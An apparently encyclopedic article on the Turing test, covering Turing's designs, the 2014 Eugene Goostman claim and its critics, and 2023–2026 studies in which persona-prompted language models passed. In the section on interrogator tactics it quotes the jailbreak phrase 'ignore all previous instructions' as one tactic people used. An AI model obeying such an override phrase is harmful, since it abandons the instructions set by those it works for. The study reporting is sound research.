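# The Turing test as a milestone: who claimed to pass it, and what passing showed

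## 1950 to 2013: Turing's test and how it became a milestone

In the Turing test, a person questions a machine by text and tries to tell it from a human being. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the test in 1950, calling it the imitation game, and offered it as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. For decades afterwards, many people in and around AI treated a pass as a milestone that the field would one day reach. The organisers of a 2014 event announced that a chatbot had passed, and between 2024 and 2026 researchers reported passes by large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. How significant those announcements are depends partly on what Turing proposed, which differs in several ways from the tests that people later ran.

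### The game of 1950

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a parlour game played entirely by people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Everyone types so that voices do not reveal who is who. If the interrogator asks how long X's hair is, and X is the man, he can reply that his longest strands are about nine inches. Turing thought the woman's best strategy was probably to tell the truth, but that this would not help much because the man can also insist that he is the woman.

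Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman.

The words "as often" make the test a comparison between two games. If interrogators choose wrongly in three out of ten games when a man imitates a woman, a machine does well if they also choose wrongly in about three out of ten games against it. If the men are excellent liars, the target rises towards five in ten, the rate expected from guessing. Turing named no fixed percentage. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), takes the man-imitates-woman game to be part of the scoring procedure for this reason, while Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges dismissed it as a red herring. Turing's wording favours Copeland's reading, but later in the paper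 Turing restated the game more loosely, with a man in the woman's place, and asked only whether a computer could play its part "satisfactorily". Nearly everyone who has run the test since has dropped the first game and used a fixed number instead. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, returned to the two-game comparison and complained that nobody before them had followed Turing's instructions.

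Turing liked the question-and-answer format because it could cover almost any field of human activity without testing looks or physical strength. He called the human or machine answering the questions a witness. In his sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet and solves a chess problem. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it takes about 30 seconds and gives 105621, which is 100 too low.

Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might similarly lose because it thinks in a way quite unlike ours. Turing called this objection a very strong one, but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well. A win is therefore much more informative than a loss. Copeland concludes that Turing was offering a criterion for thinking, not a definition. On this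 reading, success might be enough to establish thinking without being necessary for it.

In 1956 the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine that merely looks up each reply in an enormous table of stored responses. It would win the game, but few people would say that it thought. Copeland answers that no real computer could store such a table or search it in a reasonable time, and that Turing needed his criterion to hold only in the actual world. That seems right about the table, but it leaves open whether some other method, less demanding than human-level thought, might also win.

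### The jury of 1952

Two years later, Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury. He described the new design in Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The jury questions one witness at a time, quite a number of times, and sometimes the witness really is a man. For the machine to pass, a "considerable proportion" of the jury, who should not be experts on machines, "must be taken in by the pretence". The jurors could ask anything, and the machine could use tricks to seem more human.

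The 1950 design is now known as the three-party test and the 1952 design as the two-party test. A three-party test is usually scored by win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Guessing gives a win rate of 50%. A two-party test is scored by pass rate, the share of games in which the interrogator judges a witness to be human. For the pass rate, 50% is not a natural benchmark, because an interrogator who trusts everybody would give every machine a perfect score. A machine's pass rate is best compared with the pass rate of real people.

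Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two reasons to think the three-party test is harder than the two-party test. The interrogator can compare the machine with a real person instead of a mental picture of how people behave, and also knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine. They add that a good score on the two-party test shows only that people might easily mistake the machine for a human, whereas a 50% win rate on the three-party test means that interrogators cannot tell the two apart.

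### Two forecasts

The most quoted number in Turing's paper, 70%, comes from a prediction and is not part of either design. Several sections after the rules, where he sets out his own beliefs before answering his critics, Turing wrote that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits to play the game well. By "well" he meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The computer then working at Manchester could hold about 165,000 digits, so he was assuming that capacity would grow about six thousandfold.

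Here Turing is predicting how far programmers would have got by around the year 2000. He never connects this prediction to the question of whether a machine has done as well as the man. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time is also doing much better than guessing, so this would be an odd point at which to declare that the machine had succeeded. In the next lines, Turing also predicts that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. The organisers of the 2014 event nevertheless used the corresponding 30% error rate as their pass mark, which Temtsin and colleagues rightly call a misinterpretation.

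Turing was far more guarded on the radio in 1952. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who studied the scripts, reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that he expected it to take "at least 100 years", or until at least 2052, before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", in Newman's phrase. The two forecasts are compatible, since fooling an average person three times in ten after five minutes is much easier than withstanding unrestricted questioning. Turing may also have grown more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a bad reception for the paper had made him "excessively cautious".

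Turing left many other details open, and anyone who wanted to hold the test had to decide them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, called him "very specifically nonspecific" about such details. Turing mentioned five minutes only in his forecast, and the rules set no time limit. He gave no minimum number of games and never said how large a "considerable proportion" had to be. He described the interrogator as average in one place and as no expert on machines in another, which still covers nearly everybody. The rules give each player an aim but no incentive to try hard. All of these can affect the result. Five minutes shared between two witnesses leaves about two and a half minutes for each, and an interrogator who wants to finish quickly will presumably catch fewer machines than one who stands to gain from being right.

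### How the test acquired prizes and deadlines

Turing does not seem to have wanted anyone to run the test soon. He asked why the experiment should not be tried straight away, and answered that his question was about imaginable computers, not existing ones. His friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as propaganda, meant to persuade philosophers and scientists that computers were more than calculating engines.

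Programs that could hold a simple conversation arrived in the 1960s. The best known is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It follows simple rules, picking out a keyword in what the user types and turning the sentence into a question, much as a psychotherapist might. It has no knowledge of what the words mean. People still credited it with human qualities, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. This was an early sign that a machine's score would depend on how credulous the interrogator was. Researchers including Jones and Bergen still use ELIZA as a weak opponent that attentive interrogators should identify as a machine.

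The Loebner Prize was an annual contest based on Turing's game that ran from 1991 to 2019. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the best chatbot won a bronze medal and several thousand dollars, however weak the entrants were. Silver, worth $25,000, required a chatbot to fool half of the interrogators in a three-party test. Gold, worth $100,000, required it to pass a version for which it also needed a robotic body. The organisers tried conversation lengths from 5 to 25 minutes. No program won the silver or the gold.

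A date came with the wager between Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000, payable to the winner's chosen charity, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would. Their rules are far stricter than anything in Turing's forecast:

- Three interrogators each question four witnesses, one computer and three humans, by text message for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial, and a session has at least three trials.
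- The interrogators must not know the humans, personally or by reputation. All four witnesses may invent their life stories.
- At least two of the three interrogators must judge the computer to be human.
- Each interrogator also ranks the witnesses from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

The separate verdicts resemble those of Turing's 1952 jury, and the ranking brings back the direct comparison in his 1950 test. A committee of one member for each side and one neutral member settles the remaining details, and its main task is to prevent cheating. Because the two men could foresee brain implants, the rules also exclude human witnesses with machine-enhanced intelligence.

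Nobody has won the bet yet. Kurzweil did not try to collect in 2014. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found that year's chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. Later passes by LLMs do not settle the bet either, because they came in conversations of minutes and under different rules. To win, Kurzweil needs a pass under the bet's own terms before the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers such wagers and adjudicates each one when its end date passes, according to its *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020). Forecasters have favoured Kurzweil. On Metaculus' public forecasting page *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), the chance of such a pass stood at 85% in September 2025, though that figure is now more than a year old.

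### What a pass was supposed to mean

Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed about whether a computer would pass, but much less about what passing would require. Kapor allowed that a computer might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win a television quiz, since these depend on recall. Conversation was different, he argued, because people learn mainly by living in a body, and most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit and never written down. A machine that learned by reading would therefore never acquire this knowledge, and a smart interrogator could expose it just by asking about such things. The argument was good in that it led to a definite prediction, but that prediction has fared badly. In Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experience were among the least effective, perhaps because LLMs train on so much text about it.

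Kurzweil held that a machine could not pass "a properly designed Turing test" through tricks, or through any method simpler than those underlying human intelligence. He thought a machine that passed would have fully human intelligence and would soon "necessarily soar past it", because electronic circuits run millions of times faster than nerve cells and machines can instantly copy their knowledge to one another. This argument depends heavily on the test being "properly designed", which is presumably why the bet calls for two-hour interviews. Kurzweil did not regard the test as a test of consciousness, and thought that no objective test of consciousness could exist without philosophical assumptions.

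Specialists were less united. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees of AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They asked when AI would pass the Turing test and when it would reach other milestones, including Nobel-quality scientific work. Most respondents expected human-level AI within decades, but they disagreed sharply about the dates and the order of the milestones. One thought that a machine capable of creative science would probably be easier to build than a convincing imitation of a person, because much of human psychology, such as the tendency to get bored, only gets in the way of science. If so, AI that could transform research might arrive before any machine passed the test, which would make the test an unreliable early warning.

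## 2014: the Eugene Goostman claim and the case against it

On 8 June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, had become the first program to pass the Turing test. The university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) put the pass mark at "more than 30%" and reported that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. But according to the organisers' own papers, only 20% of the judges called Eugene human, and the other 13% counted as convinced could not decide.

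### The event and its score sheets

Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor, and Huma Shah, a research fellow who had written a doctoral thesis on Turing tests, ran the tests at the Royal Society in London. The announcement gave the date as Saturday 7 June, the 60th anniversary of Turing's death, but the games began the day before. Thirty judges took part, among them a television actor, a member of the House of Lords and a professor of AI. Each judge played five three-party games, one against each of the five competing programs, for a total of 150 games and 300 conversations. Eugene played only one game with each judge, so its score rests on 30 games.

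Each game lasted five minutes, shared between the two witnesses. The judges knew that one witness was a human and the other a machine, but they did not have to say which was which. The score sheet let them mark each witness separately as human, machine or unsure (Warwick and Shah, 2015, *Can machines think*). Four judges decided that both Eugene and the real person were human, even though they knew this was impossible.

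Warwick and Shah gave Eugene a point whenever the judge failed to call it a machine. They describe this rule as strict, because they could also have counted judges who spotted Eugene but misjudged the person. Their verdict-by-verdict account makes it possible to work out the score under other rules:

| What counts as a success for Eugene | Judges (of 30) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge got either witness wrong, or was unsure about either | 13 | 43% |
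| The judge did not call Eugene a machine (the organisers' rule) | 10 | 33% |
| The judge called Eugene human | 6 | 20% |
| The judge called Eugene human and the real person a machine | 2 | 7% |

None of these figures is a win rate, since no judge had to choose between the two witnesses, but they allow a rough estimate of one. Three judges rated Eugene as more human than the person, 20 rated the person as more human, and seven gave both the same verdict. If those seven had split evenly when forced to choose, Eugene's win rate would have been about 22%. Even if all seven had chosen Eugene, it would have been 33%, well short of 50%. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA had a win rate of 23% in the three-party test that Jones and Bergen ran many years later. The conditions differed too much for a precise comparison, but Eugene does not look like a great advance on ELIZA.

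Counting "unsure" as a success also allowed a program to score without saying anything. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes a conversation in which a technical fault apparently kept one of the other programs, Cleverbot, silent throughout. The judge typed six messages, got no reply, and marked it unsure, which earned Cleverbot a point. Neither of the two points it earned that weekend can have come from a judge who thought it was human, because *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) reports that no judge did. Warwick and Shah accept that a machine could pass by saying nothing, or even by being switched off, and take this to show that passing has little to do with intelligence, but a simpler conclusion is that "unsure" should not have counted.

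### One judge's difference

Ten out of 30 is the lowest score that clears a mark of "more than 30%". Nine would have been exactly 30%. So if just one of the four unsure judges had ticked "machine" instead, there would have been no pass to announce, at least under the published rule. (Warwick and Shah later gave the mark as 30% or more, which nine would have met.)

With so few games, chance matters a great deal. The 95% confidence interval around 10 out of 30 runs from about 17% to 53%, so the result is consistent both with a program that fools one judge in six and with one that judges cannot tell from a person. Five programs competed, which made it more likely that at least one would cross the threshold by luck. Elbot, the runner-up, finished on 27%, only two judges behind.

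On 23 June 2012, the 100th anniversary of Turing's birth, Eugene had won a contest at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Turing had worked. *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize* (Owano, 2012) describes a contest with 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and five programs. Eugene scored 29%, and Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012) reported that it had nearly reached the pass mark. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (Shah, 2014) lists its scores as 25% in 2008, 29.17% in 2012 and 33% in 2014. Warwick and Shah saw steady improvement in the best machine's performance over those years.

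The increase from 2012 to 2014 was little more than one judge in 30, too small to show that the program had improved. A program that fooled 29% of judges on average would fool ten or more out of 30 in over a third of such events by chance alone. The contests also differed in format, since the one in 2012 mixed two-party and three-party games. Before the 2014 event, Veselov's team reworked the part of the program that steered the conversation. This may have helped, but the scores are not enough to tell.

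### How the program worked

Vladimir Veselov, a Russian-born software engineer living in the United States, had worked on Eugene since 2001 with Eugene Demchenko and others. In The Calvert Journal's *Man vs machine* (2014), Veselov distinguished chatbots that learn from their conversations, such as Cleverbot, from those that come with predetermined answers, such as Eugene. When Eugene had no answer, it redirected the conversation by asking a question.

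David Auerbach, writing in Slate (2014), worked through a transcript from 2012. His best guess was that the program matched words, with little or no grasp of what the judge meant. When the judge asked about tomorrow's weather, the word "weather" triggered a prepared joke about meteorologists. Asked to name a favourite school subject, Eugene replied that it was hard to decide, which would have worked equally well for a favourite food. When the judge misspelled "football", Eugene gave a vague answer and tried to move on. When the judge spelled it correctly in the next question, Eugene gave a stock line about sports.

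The ten successful conversations from 2014 follow the same pattern. Eugene asked all ten judges where they were from, and asked seven of them about their work. These friendly questions took up time that the judges could have spent testing the program. A judge explaining that she was an actress from Dorset, for example, was not testing it. Each judge sent Eugene between four and nine messages, about six on average, so the program had to sound human for only a few replies.

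Veselov explained in the University of Reading announcement that Eugene could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything. Being Ukrainian likewise excused his English. Many critics regarded the use of such a character as cheating, although the designers of later tests would also give their programs a character to play. The transcripts suggest that the boy's age helped the program less than the critics supposed. Eugene gave his age in only one of the ten conversations, and of the six judges who called the program human, just two took it for a teenager. Four of the six thought they were talking to a non-native speaker of English. One thought Eugene was an adult native speaker, so lowered expectations do not easily explain that judge's verdict.

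The human witnesses also helped the program, because their answers were often short and dull. They were unpaid and had been told only to be themselves and keep their identities private. One of them asked what the Royal Society was, although the test was taking place in its building. Another, asked how many left hands she had, answered "The same as right hands". The judge decided she was a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation.

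### The objections and the organisers' replies

Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, objected in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* that the organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for a pass mark. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same complaint. Warwick insisted in RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test* (2014) that Turing had "clearly stated" the mark. The following year, he and Shah conceded that Turing's sentence looked more like a prediction, but argued that it was the only place where he gave a definite hurdle. That is a reason to want to use the number, but it does not show that Turing meant it as a rule.

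The critics also thought the questioning was far too gentle. Aaronson tried the version of Eugene then online and published the results in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, the program answered that it could not make a choice right now and added, "And I forgot to ask you where you are from". When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4", and it gave the same answer for an ant.

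Aaronson allowed that a more recent version might exist. Warwick and Shah stressed this, arguing that a bot on the web may have little in common with the one that competed, and that somebody who already knows it is a bot is not conducting a Turing test. Both points are fair, but they are not enough to defend Eugene. The web version's line about forgetting to ask where the other person is from appears word for word in four of the ten conversations from the Royal Society, so the two versions evidently shared much of their script. A judge who did not know whether Eugene was a bot could also have asked about Mount Everest.

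Few of the judges whom Eugene fooled asked anything of the kind, and several chatted about the weather. Veselov told RFE/RL (2014) that many judges did not know how to ask tricky questions, though he added that Turing had wanted ordinary people as judges. Bennie Mols, a science writer who served as a judge, wrote in Communications of the ACM (2014) that he had asked more searching questions. He asked one witness about the war in Ukraine, a favourite memory and whether the glass was half full. The witness promised to get back to him the next day about Ukraine and mentioned its "makers", and Mols easily identified it as a chatbot.

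Warwick and Shah had some evidence that telling humans from machines is harder than it looks. After a similar contest in 2008, an Oxford philosophy professor and his students wrote in an article that they had easily told them apart. According to Warwick and Shah, they had been right in only five of their nine games. One of the judges Eugene fooled in 2014 was a robotics expert. Still, Warwick and Shah accepted that no program of the time was likely to fool 30% of a jury of experts, and that convincing half-hour conversations were a long way off. They defended the five-minute limit partly by arguing that the technology was not ready for anything longer. This is a sensible way to design a chatbot contest, but an awkward defence of a historic milestone, because it means fitting the test to what programs can already do.

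Several critics argued that Eugene showed nothing new. Aaronson asked what it demonstrated that ELIZA had not, and cited an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who had studied the Loebner Prize. Shieber compared trying to reach AI by fooling ever more naive people with chatbots to trying to achieve powered flight by jumping ever higher on a pogo stick. Shanahan mentioned PARRY, a 1972 program that imitated a patient with schizophrenia and fooled 48% of psychiatrists.

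Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* (2014) cited Cleverbot as another earlier "pass", with a score of 59%. That score came from a festival in Guwahati, India, on 3 September 2011. Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011) describes a series of four-minute typed conversations, some with Cleverbot and some with people. However, the 59.3% summarised 1,334 votes on how human the conversations seemed, on a scale from 0 to 10, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test*. Real people scored only 63.3%, KurzweilAI's *Software tricks people into thinking it is human* (2011) reported. Shah was sceptical at the time and asked whether the participants had ever used a chatbot before.

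Cleverbot scored 7% at the Royal Society, where judges compared it directly with a person, so its 59% does not show that it had outdone Eugene. The program may have changed between the two tests, but the different procedures probably explain more of such a large gap. Warwick could reasonably argue that the 2014 event was more rigorous than its predecessors, because it had independent adjudicators, unrestricted topics and more side-by-side games than any earlier contest.

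The organisers' best reply was to Shanahan, who had argued that the test could not have been passed because human-level AI was still very far away. Warwick and Shah answered that Turing never offered a test of human-level intelligence, and that a pass shows only that a machine can hold its own in a short conversation. Auerbach had made a similar point in Slate, arguing that people who complained that Eugene could not think were really complaining about the test. That seems right, since whether a program has passed depends on the rules, and showing that it is stupid does not settle the question. But if a pass means so little, it is hard to see why Warwick had told the press that this one would "go down in history as one of the most exciting".

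### What Veselov and the newspapers said

Veselov made only modest claims for Eugene. He told RFE/RL that it was "more of an entertainment technology" and not a historic step for AI, and in The Calvert Journal he doubted that it was an achievement in computer science. He had not prepared it for obvious questions about the crisis in Ukraine, because new material could interfere with the old patterns. Eugene still named Leonid Kuchma, who had left office in 2005, as president. Aaronson, who quotes Veselov's verdict of "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise", blamed Warwick and credulous journalists rather than Veselov.

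NPR and The Washington Post reported the pass as fact, according to Knight Science Journalism, a site that reviewed science reporting. Sceptical articles followed within a day or so, but some corrections to the original stories were slight. The Verge changed its headline from "Computer passes Turing Test" to "Computer allegedly passes Turing Test", made the same change in the text, and added a note that mentioned a controversy without explaining it. The University of Reading changed its description of Eugene from "supercomputer" to "computer programme" in its announcement, but kept the statement that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human.

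## 2023 to 2026: the studies in which language models passed

Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known experiments in which LLMs passed a Turing test. Their designs avoided several weaknesses of the 2014 event. They did not let interrogators answer "unsure", used ELIZA to check whether interrogators were paying attention, and based most of the important results on 100 games or more. In 2024 interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 54% of two-party games. In a three-party test published in the journal PNAS in May 2026, they picked the later GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person in 73% of games.

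### The two-party tests

In the first study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) recruited players through social media for an online game with a five-minute limit. They tested 45 combinations of a model (GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5), a prompt and a setting for how random the replies were. Their analysis covered 4,730 games.

GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 49.7%, depending on the prompt. GPT-3.5 reached 20% at most, slightly less than ELIZA's 22%, while human participants scored 66%. Prompts that asked for more spelling and grammar mistakes generally did better. Picking the best of 45 candidates after seeing the results slightly inflates its pass rate, so the next step was to test an adapted version of the winning prompt on new participants.

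Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran the test with 500 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A hundred of them were the human witnesses, and the other 400 each questioned one witness, either a person or a program, for about 100 games with each type of witness. The questioners judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%.

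Before the experiment, Jones and Bergen registered a rule that GPT-4 would pass if ELIZA's pass rate was significantly below 50% and GPT-4's was not. The ELIZA condition was meant to show that interrogators could catch a weak program. GPT-4 met this rule, but interrogators called people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, which makes the result less impressive. If half of the witnesses had been people and half GPT-4, interrogators judging at these rates would have been right about 57% of the time. This is poor but better than guessing, so the paper's title is a little too strong.

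The human rate also shows how suspicious interrogators had become, since they took a third of the real people for machines. Jones and Bergen expect such mistakes to become more common as people's opinion of AI rises. In a later replication, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, reached 77%, compared with 67% for people in the original experiment, although the interrogators were different.

### The persona prompt

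Under the successful prompt of 2023 and 2024, the model had to play a young, "kind of sassy" character who typed mostly in lowercase, misspelled words, swore occasionally and never wrote a full sentence where a word or two would do. The character was bad at maths, knew little and admitted it freely. The model was also not supposed to try very hard to convince anyone that it was human.

The rest of the prompt supplied things a person would know, such as the rules of the game, recent news, a name, a home city and the current time. If the interrogator asked about the weather, the model was to make an educated guess. The software delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

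For the three-party test, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts on seven models and kept the best prompt, which gave the model the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also wrote a version without the persona. It still contained the background information and told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, so the two versions differed only in the advice on how to behave.

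Temtsin and colleagues liken the 2024 prompt to Eugene Goostman's boy persona because both give the machine an excuse for ignorance. The comparison is fair, but the 2024 persona, an offhand young native speaker, is much more common online than a 13-year-old Ukrainian, and the interrogator has to make fewer allowances for it.

### The three-party tests

Jones and Bergen first released their three-party results in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students from their own university and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as a human witness. Games lasted up to five minutes, with the two conversations side by side on a split screen. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

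The table gives the win rates, including those from a later experiment with 15-minute games. LLaMa-3.1-405B is a model from Meta.

| Machine witness | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
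| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate. GPT-4o, which had no persona, did no better than ELIZA, a program some sixty years old. Part of the reason is that interrogators by then had a clear idea of how a chatbot talks, so a polite and knowledgeable assistant was easier to recognise than ELIZA. One interrogator who judged ELIZA to be the human explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

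A model passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, again provided that ELIZA's is. GPT-4.5 with the persona far exceeded this requirement, winning 111 of its 147 games with online participants. Random guessing would produce an average of 73.5 wins, and between 62 and 85 in about 95% of such experiments. GPT-4.5 also won 74 of 107 games with the students.

LLaMa's pass among the students is much weaker. It won 49 of 108 games, five fewer than the 54 expected from guessing. Guessing would give a result that low about one time in five, so the students may have been unable to tell LLaMa from a person. But the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 36% to 55%, so they may also have been able to pick the person nearly two times in three.

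A rule like this is easier to satisfy in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 without a persona won only 32 of 76 games (42%) with online participants, which was not significantly below 50% either. The same rate over 120 games would have failed. With both groups of participants combined, the model won 50 of 141 games and clearly failed.

### Longer games

The five-minute games were short even by the standards of 2014. The median conversation had eight messages, so a witness typically wrote only about four replies. To test whether more time would help interrogators identify the machines, Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games with 205 online participants. Each game lasted exactly 15 minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5.

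GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%) and LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%), while ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). The GPT-5 and LLaMa results are stronger evidence of passing than LLaMa's result with the students. The confidence interval for GPT-5's win rate runs from about 51% to 67%, so interrogators probably could not pick out the person. LLaMa's interval starts at about 48%, so even at the low end interrogators were barely better than chance. The evidence that GPT-5 did better than people is borderline.

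GPT-5's 59% win rate in 15 minutes is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 scored with online participants in five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues point out that either the extra time or the change of model could explain the drop. LLaMa is a better test of the effect of time because it played under both limits. Its win rate with online participants fell from 65% to 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More time may help interrogators somewhat, but they still could not reliably identify either model in 15 minutes.

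### What interrogators asked

In the five-minute three-party games, 61% of games included small talk about the witness's day or personal details, and 50% included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. In 19%, the interrogator asked outright whether the witness was human.

Some of the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or hit keys at random. Others tried "jailbreaks", phrases meant to make an LLM abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen caution that these tactics may not explain the higher accuracy, since people who think of them may be better interrogators anyway.

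Questions about human experience seem to have become less effective at distinguishing people from language models. In the 2024 two-party test, interrogators who asked them were right 75% of the time, nearly as often as those who asked about logic or maths (78%). In the later three-party test, questions about human experience and the weather were among the least effective. Better models are a likely reason, although the format and the participants had also changed.

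When interrogators explained their verdicts, they mostly cited writing style and the flow of the conversation. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who decided that a witness was human because it did not know something "any AI should know". A machine now has to hide much of its knowledge to pass, as Turing's imaginary witness did when it took 30 seconds over an addition and got it wrong.

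The students were better interrogators than the online participants regardless of what they asked, perhaps because they could quiz a fellow student about campus slang or places to eat. People who knew more about LLMs were more accurate in the 2023 public game, but this knowledge did not reliably help in 2024 or in the three-party tests. Players in the 2023 game also improved with practice. Interrogators can probably learn to do better, but participants in the three-party tests had only a few games each and were not told whether their verdicts were right.

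### A test with no time limit

Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand obtained a very different result. They ran the two games Turing described in 1950, one with a machine imitating a human and one with a man imitating a woman, and analysed 37 rounds of each. Each participant played only once. The interrogator sat in a separate room with one laptop for each witness, questioned the witnesses for as long as seemed necessary, and then gave a verdict by sticking a label on each laptop.

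Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, in 36 of 37 games, but they correctly identified a man imitating a woman in only 16 of 37. (One sentence of the paper swaps these two figures, but the abstract and the statistical analysis match this reading.) The machine clearly failed by Turing's own comparison, because it fooled interrogators once and the men fooled them 21 times.

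Time does not look like the main reason other researchers reported passes, although Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain them. Their games against the machine did last longer, about 14 minutes on average, but LLaMa and GPT-5 passed in 15-minute games. In the Canterbury experiment, interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games, and they were right in all four games that ended within five minutes. These two findings are weak evidence, because interrogators stopped when they felt ready and made only one mistake against the machine.

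The prompt is a better candidate. Temtsin and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at the university and make frequent grammatical errors, but also to reply "in formal language" in up to two sentences, answer questions strictly and ask few of its own. The result was presumably quite close to the polite assistant that interrogators had learned to recognise, and far from the casual characters that had worked for Jones and Bergen. Temtsin and colleagues checked that the chatbot could stay in character for ten questions, whereas Jones and Bergen had compared dozens of prompts over thousands of games.

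The model probably mattered too. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and is older than GPT-4o, which interrogators in California identified as the machine in 79% of three-party games when it had no persona. An older model with an unhelpful prompt could well do worse. The setting may also have contributed, as the Canterbury interrogators practised with the chat software beforehand and shared a campus with the character they were questioning. Jones and Bergen showed how much the prompt alone can matter, but the Canterbury experiment used a single model, prompt and setting, so it cannot separate these causes. Running GPT-4-Turbo with the slang-using persona in the same Canterbury setting would help isolate the effect of the prompt.

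Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that LLMs have passed the Turing test are premature, and think their result may hold for other LLMs. Their experiment is good evidence that one model failed with one prompt. They did not test GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so it does little to undermine the results for those models.

Restrepo Echavarría's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing test* (2025) describes a small three-party test in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine in nine of ten seven-minute games. Restrepo Echavarría concluded that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98% probability of passing, but this seems to misread the figure, which is the probability that someone guessing at random would be right in exactly nine of ten games. The result suggests that the interrogators were not guessing, but ten games are too few to show much more.

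### Watching a conversation and asking the questions

Nature Human Behaviour published the largest of these studies in October 2026. The preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports 72,191 "Turing-like" tests with 1,916 human judges. The tests covered six tasks, including captioning images and guessing where a person would look in a picture. In most tasks, the judge saw a finished response and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

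For the conversation task, judges read completed exchanges. They recognised human speakers 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, an average of just under 57%, which is about the same as in the 2024 two-party test. Conversations between two copies of Blenderbot, an older chatbot, passed as human slightly more often than conversations between two people. Simple classification programs that the researchers trained on such material did much better than the human judges.

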